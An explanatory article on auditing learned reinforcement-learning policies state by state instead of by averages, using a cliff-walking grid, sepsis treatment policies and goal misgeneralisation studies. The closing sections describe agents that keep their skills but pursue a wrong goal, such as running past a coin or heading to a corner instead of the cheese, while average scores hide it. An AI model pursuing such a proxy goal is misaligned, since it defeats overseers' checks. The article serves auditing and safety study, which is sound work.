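# Auditing a learned policy state by state versus monitoring its averages

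## What a policy is and what it means to audit one

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation an agent can be in. A thermostat has a policy that somebody wrote, such as switching the heating on below 19 degrees. A learned policy comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training one, a program tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its rule to increase the total reward. The finished rule is usually stored in the weights of a neural network rather than written out, so a person who wants to know what it prescribes in some situation has to give the network that situation and see which action it outputs.

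Aggregate monitoring means judging such a rule by statistics pooled over many decisions, such as the mean reward per run or the number of accidents per thousand runs. A state-level audit means looking up the actions the rule prescribes in specific situations and deciding whether each action is acceptable.

### A whole policy in one table

Most learned policies are far too big to print, but a toy one fits on a page. Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a small test environment for reinforcement learning, is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The player starts in the bottom-left cell and has to reach the bottom-right one by moving up, down, left or right. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step brings a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff brings −100 and puts the player back at the start. The run ends when the player reaches the goal.

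Here is a complete, invented policy for that grid. Each arrow shows the prescribed move, × marks the cliff, and G marks the goal.

| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | ↓ |
| 1 | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | ↓ |
| 2 | ↑ | → | → | → | → | → | ↓ | → | → | → | → | ↓ |
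| 3 (start at 0) | ↑ | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | G |

From the start, the player goes up two cells, along row 1 to the right-hand edge, and down to the goal. This takes 15 steps, two more than the shortest safe route, and the path is the same every time. Someone who watched a thousand runs would record a score of −15 for each and no falls.

Now look at row 2, column 6. The arrow points straight into the cliff.

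Both findings are correct, because the score measures how well the policy does on average and the arrow shows what it does in one cell. Ordinary runs would never reveal that arrow, since none of them passes through the cell. The arrow also doesn't show how often a player will be there.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model that connects these notions is the Markov decision process (MDP). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five components, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$.

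A state $s$ is the information on which the policy bases its next action, and the state space $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states the policy could be given. In the grid, a state is the cell where the player stands. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the immediate reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that $P$ depends only on the present state and action, however the player got there.

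A policy $\pi$ is a function from states to actions, $\pi(s)=a$, or more generally from states to probabilities over actions, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a lookup table can represent any such function when there are finitely many states and actions. The table above is an example. Control engineers call the agent the controller and its environment the plant.

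A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. Its probability is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The probability of a trajectory is the chance of starting in its first state, multiplied at every step by the chance that the policy picks the action taken and the chance that the environment then moves to the next state. (Murphy adds a factor for random rewards, which the cliff grid does not have.) In the cliff grid every factor is 0 or 1, so exactly one trajectory from the start has nonzero probability.

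The return is the total reward of a run, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward seven steps away counts for slightly less than half its value, and the 15-step walk has a return of about −7.9 instead of −15. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a run that never ends could have an infinite return. Runs in the grid end, so $\gamma = 1$ is harmless there.

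The Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

In the bad cell, row 2, column 6, with $\gamma = 1$, moving right reaches the goal in 6 steps, so $Q=-6$. Moving up reaches it in 8, so $Q=-8$. Moving down, as the policy prescribes, gives a reward of −100 for the fall and then −15 for a new walk from the start, so $Q=-115$. Moving left gives $Q=-117$, because the policy then moves right, back to column 6, and down over the edge. A Q-value is also an average, but it applies to one state and one action, so an auditor can use it to check a single decision, which a mean over whole runs does not allow.

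Occupancy is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Counted for state-action pairs in the same way, occupancy gives the expected return directly, as the reward of each pair weighted by how much the policy visits it:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

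With $\gamma=0.9$, the start cell has occupancy 0.1, the next cell 0.09, the one after that 0.081, and so on along the route. Row 2, column 6 has occupancy zero, so turning its arrow to the right changes no term in the sum and leaves the expected return the same. This is why averages miss what a policy does in rare or unvisited states.

Where a policy's occupancy $d^{\pi}(s)$ is above zero, dividing $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ by it gives $\pi(a\mid s)$. Where it is zero, the division is undefined, and two policies that differ only in states they never enter have identical occupancies. *AutoQD* (2025), a paper on finding varied behaviours automatically, treats occupancy as a complete characterisation of a policy's behaviour, but this holds only for states the policy enters.

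### All states, reachable states, visited states

Auditing every state requires first defining which states count. The cliff grid has 48 numbered cells, but Farama Foundation counts only 37 possible states, because the player never stands in the cliff and the run ends at the goal. The policy in the table passes through 15 of these in normal running, and they are called its on-path states. The player reaches the other 22, the off-path states, only after a disturbance, a deviation or a change in the environment.

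Such a change can be as small as turning on the same environment's optional slippery mode, in which the player sometimes moves at right angles to the intended direction. With the policy unchanged, the player can then reach all 37 states. A player walking along row 1 can slide down into row 2, where the arrows in columns 1 to 6 lead off the cliff.

A policy can also specify actions for states that never occur. In Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to fetch a passenger and drop them at one of four places. The software numbers 500 states, but only 404 can occur. In the other 96, the passenger is already at the destination while the taxi is somewhere else, which can't happen because the run ends when the passenger is dropped off there. A table-based policy still has a row for each of the 500 states. An odd action in one of those 96 rows has no effect unless someone changes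 the environment so that the state can occur.

Visited states, the ones that appear in a log, are a smaller set still. If a policy enters some state in one run out of ten thousand, a log of a thousand runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Logs can't show off-path behaviour, and they give an incomplete record of on-path behaviour.

### How fast state spaces grow

The taxi's grid has 25 cells. Each fact added to the state multiplies the number of possible states, so including the passenger's location (five possibilities, counting "in the taxi") and destination (four) brings the total to 25 × 5 × 4 = 500.

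Sensor readings are harder to list because they vary continuously, so someone must first divide them into bins. With $b$ bins for each of $n$ readings, there are $b^n$ combinations. Four readings with ten bins each make 10,000 states, which a laptop can check almost instantly. Twelve readings make $10^{12}$ states, which take eleven and a half days to check at a million per second. Halving the bin width on all twelve increases the time to about 130 years. Even then, the auditor has tested only one point per bin, and the policy may act differently elsewhere in the same bin.

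Checking a policy on every possible input is infeasible when the inputs are camera images. A small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take $256^{7056}$ values, a number with about 17,000 digits. Nearly all of these are static that no camera would record, but excluding them does not help much because nobody has a list of the rest.

### What an audit needs

What an auditor can check depends on their access to the policy. An auditor with query access can feed in any state and read the action, while one with only logs sees just the visited states. If the policy is random, the auditor should read its action probabilities, because a handful of sampled actions will miss the unlikely ones. Many policies also have memory. In Murphy's general scheme, an agent updates an internal state after each observation and acts on that internal state. The state to audit is then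 the memory together with the latest observation, so an auditor who can set only the observation, such as a camera image, controls only part of the input.

A state-by-state audit needs a set of states, preferably ones that a person can read. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, asked three experienced reinforcement learning researchers what they would want from a tool for questioning trained agents. More than one answered that understanding a policy requires moving around its state space and seeing which actions it takes there. Three people is a small sample, but it is hard to see how else one would understand a policy. Their tool works on states made of understandable features, such as a patient's count of infected cells, and they left out pixel-based tasks.

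The third requirement is an audit criterion, the rule that decides whether an action is acceptable in a state. In the cliff grid, the number of states that fail depends on how the criterion is worded. If it forbids any move into the cliff, one of the 37 states fails. If it requires that no run begun in the state ever enter the cliff, six fail, because columns 1 to 5 of row 2 all lead to column 6, where the policy moves into the cliff. This second criterion describes a closed-loop property, one that depends on the policy and its environment running together over time, so it can't be verified by checking each arrow separately. If the criterion requires the best possible return from every state, eight fail. These are the same six plus the start and row 2, column 0, from which the policy's detour through row 1 takes two steps more than the shortest safe route, though many safety engineers would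 prefer the detour.

A criterion can also depend on facts that the state leaves out. An MDP assumes that the policy's input includes everything relevant. A robot with one camera doesn't meet that assumption. If an empty corridor and a corridor with a child behind a door produce the same image, the policy gives the same action for both. Whoever writes the criterion has to decide which corridor to judge that action by.

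Finally, an audit needs a record of coverage, meaning which part of the state space the auditor examined and how the auditor chose it. If two auditors check whether the policy ever moves into the cliff, one might check only the 15 states that appear in the logs of normal runs and find nothing wrong, while the other checks all 37 and finds the arrow in column 6. Without the coverage record, readers could take the first auditor's clean result to apply to the whole grid.

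*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, one run, or one action. An audit also needs a criterion, which an explanation doesn't supply, but auditors can use several of the same tools. When the list of states is finite and short, an auditor can check every entry. For continuous state spaces, mathematicians and engineers prove that a property holds across whole regions. Others train a surrogate, a simpler, readable model such as a decision tree that imitates the policy, or pick out a few informative states for a person to review. Testers who care mainly about disasters search for states where the policy fails. All these methods need adapting for agents built on language models, whose state is a long stretch of text.

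## What averages can and cannot show

The bad arrow in the cliff grid left the mean score untouched because the expected return is a sum over state-action pairs, each weighted by its occupancy. The proof is short. The return adds up discounted rewards over time steps, and the expected reward at step $t$ is a sum over every pair the policy might be in:

$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)$$

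The second form only swaps the order of the sums. Its inner sum is the occupancy $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ divided by $1-\gamma$, so a reward earned in a rarely visited state has almost no weight.

The same algebra gives the effect of changing a single decision. Suppose someone alters policy $\pi$ in one state $s^*$, leaves every other state alone, and calls the result $\pi'$. For policies that prescribe one definite action per state,

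$$\mathbb{E}[G^{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[G^{\pi}]=\frac{d^{\pi'}(s^*)}{1-\gamma}\Big[Q^{\pi}(s^*,\pi'(s^*))-Q^{\pi}(s^*,\pi(s^*))\Big]$$

Researchers call the general version the performance difference lemma. The term in brackets is the gain or loss from taking the new action on one visit, and the factor in front is the expected (discounted) number of visits per run. A state-level audit examines the bracketed term, while a mean score shows only the product. Correcting the arrow in row 2, column 6 of the cliff grid is worth 109 points per visit, but ordinary runs never visit that cell, so the correction doesn't change their mean score.

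### One bad state in ten thousand runs

Rare states are a more common problem than unreachable ones. Suppose policies A and B are identical except in one state, which occurs in 1 run out of 10,000. In that state, B picks an action that reduces the return by 100. In all other runs, returns under either policy average 10 with a standard deviation of 2.

The formula gives a gap in mean return of 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01. If a tester runs each policy 1,000 times, each mean has a standard error of 2/√1000, or about 0.06, which is six times the gap. About 90% of the time, none of the 1,000 runs reaches the rare state, and B's record looks just like A's. In the other 10%, the tester usually gets one run with a return near −90. That lowers B's mean by 0.1, about one and a half standard errors, and anyone who looks only at the mean will put it down to chance.

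A tester comparing means would need about 360,000 runs each of A and B for the gap to be twice its standard error, while an auditor who knew which state to check would need one query.

Testers often count failures instead of averaging returns. If they see no failures in $n$ runs, the rule of three lets them claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. A policy that fails in a fraction $p$ of runs has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of producing $n$ clean runs in a row, and that chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean runs give an upper bound of 0.3%, which is thirty times B's actual rate. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs.

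The rule assumes the runs are independent and come from the same conditions as real use. Thirty thousand clean runs on dry roads give no bound on the failure rate on ice. Retraining the policy resets the count to zero, unless somebody can show the new version acts the same way in the states that matter.

### What averages are good for

Averages are still useful. A thousand runs estimate A's mean return to within about ±0.12, and a test of the same size would clearly show if a competitor scored half a point better. Averages also capture effects that build up over a run and can't be seen by judging one action at a time. For example, the detour in the cliff grid looks harmless in every cell but adds two steps overall. An average also measures how much a fault matters under the tested conditions, while an auditor who finds a bad arrow still has to work that out.

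A tester with a simulator can compare policies A and B more precisely by running both with the same random numbers. Their returns are then identical in every run that doesn't reach the critical state, so a single difference of any size is enough to locate the fault, but only if a test run reaches that state.

Averages are also an easy way to notice drift, a change over time in a system's surroundings that makes it perform worse. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an algorithm for the early detection of sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Journalists at the news site STAT re-examined the algorithm, whose accuracy score had dropped significantly because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients. That pooled score was enough to reveal a problem, but finding out which patients the algorithm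 misjudged takes a closer look.

### Tails and subgroups

Some statistics give bad runs more weight than a mean does. The simplest is the worst return in the test, which for B would be about −90 if the test included a bad run. A steadier choice is conditional value-at-risk, the mean of the worst few per cent of runs. If ordinary returns follow a bell curve, the worst 1% of A's runs average about 4.7 and the worst 1% of B's average about 3.7, a gap nearly a hundred times the gap in means. Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024), in *RLInspect*, mention earlier work that used this measure, along with the spread of returns, to compare how reliable learning algorithms are. However, these statistics reflect only the runs a test has sampled, and nine tests out of ten would contain none of B's bad runs.

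Slicing means splitting the runs into subgroups and computing a separate average for each. Suppose the state where B fails comes up only at night, and one run in a hundred takes place at night. Among night runs, the failure rate is 1 in 100, the gap in means is 1.0 instead of 0.01, and 300 runs have a 95% chance of including a failure. But somebody has to think of splitting by time of day. Splitting by everything doesn't solve this, because each slice then holds few runs and some will look bad by luck. Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold produce one false alarm on average even when no subgroup differs.

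### Scoring a policy on someone else's data

All these statistics require running the policy, which is sometimes irresponsible. A hospital, for example, would not let an untested program choose drug doses just to measure how many patients die. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates a policy's value, meaning its expected return, from data gathered while a different policy was making the decisions.

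Sepsis treatment became the standard test case. Doctors disagree widely about how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented a policy for these doses learned from hospital records.

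The study described each patient by 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, summarised every four hours. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 groups, which are the states. The 25 actions combine five fluid levels with five vasopressor levels. The reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. From the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions, the team counted how often each state led to each other state under each action, left out rarely seen transitions, and computed the policy with the highest expected return. The policy is a table with 750 rows, so one person could read all of it.

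To estimate its value they used importance sampling, which gives each recorded patient a weight:

$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy, estimated from the records, and $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation. If doctors choose a certain dose half the time and the new policy always chooses it, a patient who got that dose counts double and a patient who didn't counts zero. Each patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay. The team used the weighted version, which divides the weighted outcomes by the total weight. This makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. The team also softened the policy to follow its own recommendation 99% of the time, because otherwise a single disagreement would remove a patient from the calculation.

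On a separate database of about 79,000 admissions at 128 hospitals, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

### What reading the recommendations turned up

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, published a few months before that paper, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) examined similar sepsis policies that they had trained themselves. Three of them had also helped develop the AI Clinician. Their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes no clinical sense. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The algorithm therefore had many bad outcomes for aggressive treatment and hardly any outcomes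 for minimal treatment, so it rated minimal treatment higher.

The estimated values did not show this. When a policy always picks a single action in each state, the calculation drops every patient whose doctors departed from it even once. If doctors agreed with the policy 70% of the time, only about 1% of patients would remain after 13 decisions. In the team's test set of 3,855 patients, an average of 25 remained in the calculation, with a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for the whole set. Even a policy that copied the doctors' most common choice in every state kept only 167 patients.

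This filtering also favours policies that withhold treatment. Under one of the estimators that Gottesman and colleagues tried, a policy of never treating anyone scored best, because the only records that matched it belonged to patients who needed no drugs and were likely to live anyway. Plots of mortality against distance from the recommended dose, which the AI Clinician paper also offered as evidence, were just as weak. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U-shaped curve for a random policy and for never treating, with the fewest deaths where doctors had agreed with the policy. The curve appears regardless of the policy because sicker patients get larger doses and die more often.

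The states were also unstable. The team divided patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The four later policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. A state-by-state audit of such a policy therefore has to cover the clustering too, because rerunning it on the same data may change a patient's recommended treatment.

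Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, examined the AI Clinician. They found that in most of the 500 models in the original paper, giving no drugs at all had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They also rebuilt the method on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and followed its recommendations for one patient hour by hour. The rebuilt policy had a high estimated value, but for much of the time between hours 20 and 35 this patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum and the policy prescribed no treatment. They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to cases where the policy departs from the doctors, so the estimated value barely reflects how the policy handles the hard cases.

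The AI Clinician's developers replied to their critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected that the critics had used a small part of the data, a model of their own and only patients who received both drugs, and that one odd patient from a different model proves nothing about the AI Clinician. They agreed that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients. But they denied that the same bias inflated their own policy's score, arguing that their policy prescribes more vasopressor than doctors give. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors had taken the recommended action. They stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to treat patients.

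The objection about the single patient is fair. The figure of 513 states is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the other 237, almost a third of the total, at most one doctor in twenty did what the policy prescribes. A clinician would want to read those rows first, and the estimated value is least informative about them.

Some of the same team later checked the policy more directly. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous situations, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. They counted how often the doctors and the AI Clinician chose the hazardous action across 984,269 decision points, then retrained the policy with a penalty for those choices.

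| Policy | Estimated value (median) | Hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0 | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 99.5 | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 90 | 18,929 |

The original AI Clinician has a much higher estimated value than the doctors and a somewhat higher one than the retrained version. It is only 7% better than the doctors on hazardous decisions, however, and worse than the retrained version. The estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, partly because the new penalties lower the score. If survival and death still carried rewards of +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost no patient died, which is hard to believe for sepsis.

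Hazard counts also have limits. The rarest situation, low blood pressure combined with a sign of too little fluid, occurred at only 661 decision points, and the difference there between the AI Clinician and the doctors was not statistically significant. Doctors left patients untreated in more than half of the low-pressure cases, and Festor and colleagues think some did so deliberately because the patient was otherwise fairly well.

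Testing in hospitals has gone slowly. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a passive trial in which off-duty doctors judged the program's recommendations on batches of patient records. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the planned next step, a bedside trial with 64 participants in four intensive care units, ahead of a randomised trial. The bedside trial was due to finish in June 2023. AI Analytics' June 2026 copy of the registry entry lists its status as unknown and its last update as February 2023.

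Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a newer sepsis model on 6,928 patients with weighted importance sampling. Overall, its policy scored 2.97 points above the doctors', a statistically significant lead. The team then grouped patients by four measures of case complexity. The model scored 1.43 points below the doctors on patients whose viable treatments varied widely, and 2.98 below on patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. Neither deficit was statistically significant, but in both groups the model's score relative to the doctors' was significantly lower than for other patients. The model showed no such drop when patients were grouped by the standard severity score, so a team that checked only this obvious grouping would have missed the problem.

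The same team then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex cases, with the model's advice on all but one. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time, although following the recommendation every time would have given 31.8%. Without advice, they chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from 56.3%. The physicians often changed a poor recommendation to a neighbouring dose. For a policy that advises people, even an accurate estimate of its own value doesn't predict the outcome, because the outcome also depends on how people use the advice.

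### Sending out probes

No amount of reweighting helps when the records lack the relevant cases. If the old policy never took some action in some state and the new policy would, nothing in the log shows what happens next, and a longer log from the old policy doesn't help either. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, combine the log with a limited number of new test runs, called probes, and choose the probes to fill such gaps. They measure the gaps with

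$$\Psi(q)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi_e}(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi_e}$ is the occupancy of the policy under test and $q$ is the occupancy of the combined data. If the two match exactly, $\Psi$ equals 1. A pair that takes up 10% of the policy's time and 0.1% of the data adds 10. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the mean squared error of the estimated value is at most a constant times $\Psi$ divided by the number of runs, so a $\Psi$ of 10 calls for about ten times as many runs for the same guarantee.

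In each round, the method estimates the environment's transitions from the data so far, works out which pairs the policy under test would visit, and computes the probe policy that would reduce $\Psi$ the most. The tester then runs that probe policy and adds the results to the data. The suggested number of rounds is three. The calculation includes the constraint that a probe must begin in an ordinary starting state and move under the environment's own rules. In a grid world, a simulated moon landing and a driving task based on Waymo's road data, the method estimated policy values more accurately than the alternatives.

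Li and colleagues define auditing as measuring how well an agent would perform under its intended conditions, so their method still estimates a value and sends probes where they are needed for that estimate. A pair that the policy never visits adds nothing to $\Psi$, so row 2, column 6 of the cliff grid would get no probes. Rare states get few. A pair with a share of 0.0001 in the policy's time and 0.000001 in the data adds just 0.01, even though the data underrepresent it a hundredfold. Someone searching for policy B's serious mistake would want to probe such pairs.

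### Watching which states come up

A value estimate and a state-level audit both go out of date when live use moves into states that nobody examined. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a learned treatment policy may work badly at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of care shift. One safeguard is to monitor the states. The auditor keeps a list of examined states, the operator logs each state encountered in use, and an alarm goes off when a logged state is not on the list or a state's share of the log changes sharply.

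Suppose an auditor of the cliff grid has checked only the 15 on-path states, and someone then turns on the slippery mode. The first time the player slides into row 0, the log contains a state the auditor never checked, even if the player still reaches the goal with a respectable score.

The rule of three applies to this log as well. After 3,000 independent runs that never left the examined states, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 run in 1,000 will leave them, as long as conditions stay the same.

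Larger state spaces require grouping or plotting the states. The *RLInspect* tool compresses states with many variables into two dimensions and plots them. In one test, its plots showed that a program learning to balance a pole on a cart had explored too little of the state space. Kalra and colleagues built the tool for training, but an operator could draw the same plots from live logs. Grouping can hide unusual states. The AI Clinician assigns every new patient to the nearest of its 750 clusters, so a patient unlike anyone in the original data still gets an ordinary state number. A monitor for such a policy should also record each patient's distance from the centre of the assigned cluster.

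## Why one policy behaves differently in different situations

The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value there, and Q-values change from state to state, so a policy that did the same thing everywhere would nearly always be useless. In the cliff grid, moving right is best along most of row 1, but in column 11 it leaves the agent in place, and the best move is down. A sepsis policy that gave every patient the same amount of fluid would harm many of them. When a policy acts differently in two states, an auditor has therefore found a fault only if the difference comes from something irrelevant to the task. It is also a fault if the policy ignores a difference that matters.

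Training produces such faults in several ways, and each leaves its own pattern in a list of the policy's actions.

### States that training rarely visits

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights after each batch of experience. In the widely used policy-gradient methods, the average adjustment follows

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\;Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\nabla$ marks the change in weights that increases a quantity fastest. The expectation runs over the states and actions that the current policy produces, so a state that takes up 0.01% of the policy's time has about 0.01% of the influence on the weights.

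In a lookup table, the entry for an unvisited state would keep its starting value. In a network, all states share the same weights, so training on visited states also changes the actions in unvisited ones. Those actions are a by-product of generalisation, and training never corrects them.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how badly this can go with simulated walking robots. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robots and four algorithms. From the best runs of one agent they took states in the middle, then had a different agent take over from there. The second agent failed if the robot fell. The first agent had carried on successfully from those states, so a good policy could handle them. These are the results for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm:

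| Robot | Failures when continuing its own runs | Failures when taking over from another PPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Each humanoid agent kept its balance by holding one particular posture, and the postures differed even between agents trained with the same algorithm. The four-legged ant is hard to tip over, so gaps in its training do little harm.

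The 81.6% is also an average, taken over a different set of starting states. A mean score can expose under-training if it covers different states, but the usual test always begins from the usual starting position. In a state-level audit, the errors would be concentrated in rarely visited states and would have little else in common. It makes sense to sort the states by how often they appear in the training log and start with the rarest.

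A network's value estimates can help a little in telling the states where it will fail from those it can handle. Lan and colleagues also looked at agents trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that encourages varied behaviour. When one agent took over a humanoid from another, its estimated Q-value averaged 103 in states where it went on to fall and 305 in states where it stayed up, compared with 590 in states it had reached itself. The first two ranges overlap a lot, though. The estimates also depend on the same training data as the policy. *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) tests this on a stock-keeping problem whose data covered only one corner of the state space. The estimated Q-values were accurate in that corner and unreliable outside it.

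The problem had been visible for years in games. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a trained agent on Amidar, a game in which the player scores by walking along the line segments of a grid. When they started the agent with one segment already filled in, its score fell by an order of magnitude, even though it had less left to do. Strong Go programs that lose to odd-looking play have a similar weakness, which is covered in the later discussion of failure search. Lan and colleagues addressed the problem by restarting some training runs from states that the agent had visited earlier in its training, which cut soft actor-critic's failure rate by more than a factor of three in most settings.

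### Two goals that coincide during training

A policy's mistakes can also be systematic. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right earned the same points in training.

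*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports how often agents got the coin after it was moved. A standard agent still got it in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a small gap that may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent mostly picked up coins that lay in its way, but someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that it was a mediocre coin collector.

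Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

They also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates how good a state is and guides the policy's training. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When they made the wall permeable, the policy walked through it in all 114 cases, moving away from the position the critic rated highest. An auditor who judged the policy by the critic's estimates would therefore be checking it against a different goal that is also wrong.

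*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how training that checks only average return can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the right and wrong goals require different behavior in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its mean return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best mean, it accepts this one whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. For example, if the goals differ in 0.5% of levels and training is accurate to 1%, a mouse that ignores the cheese counts as fully trained.

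Adding training levels that separate the intended goal from a wrong one can help, but no percentage of them seems to be safe in general. Experiments in three small grid games varied the share of these levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing coins randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a different fix, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went for coins in any position.

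Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by training more on levels with high regret, where the policy's return falls far short of the best achievable. In the game with cheese in the corner, all versions of this method learned the right goal with 1% separating levels. Most versions still failed when such levels were rare enough, and in the most complex game one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

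An auditor can find a wrong goal by moving one object and holding everything else fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 cheese positions in one maze and recorded the return for each. A policy that heads for the corner scores only where the cheese lies on its route, and a map of its actions would show arrows converging on the corner wherever the cheese is. That regularity distinguishes a wrong goal from under-training. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition also relies on it, requiring that the reward be low and that the pursuit of some goal explain the runs better than a fixed reaction to surroundings does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward, so an auditor has to set the threshold.

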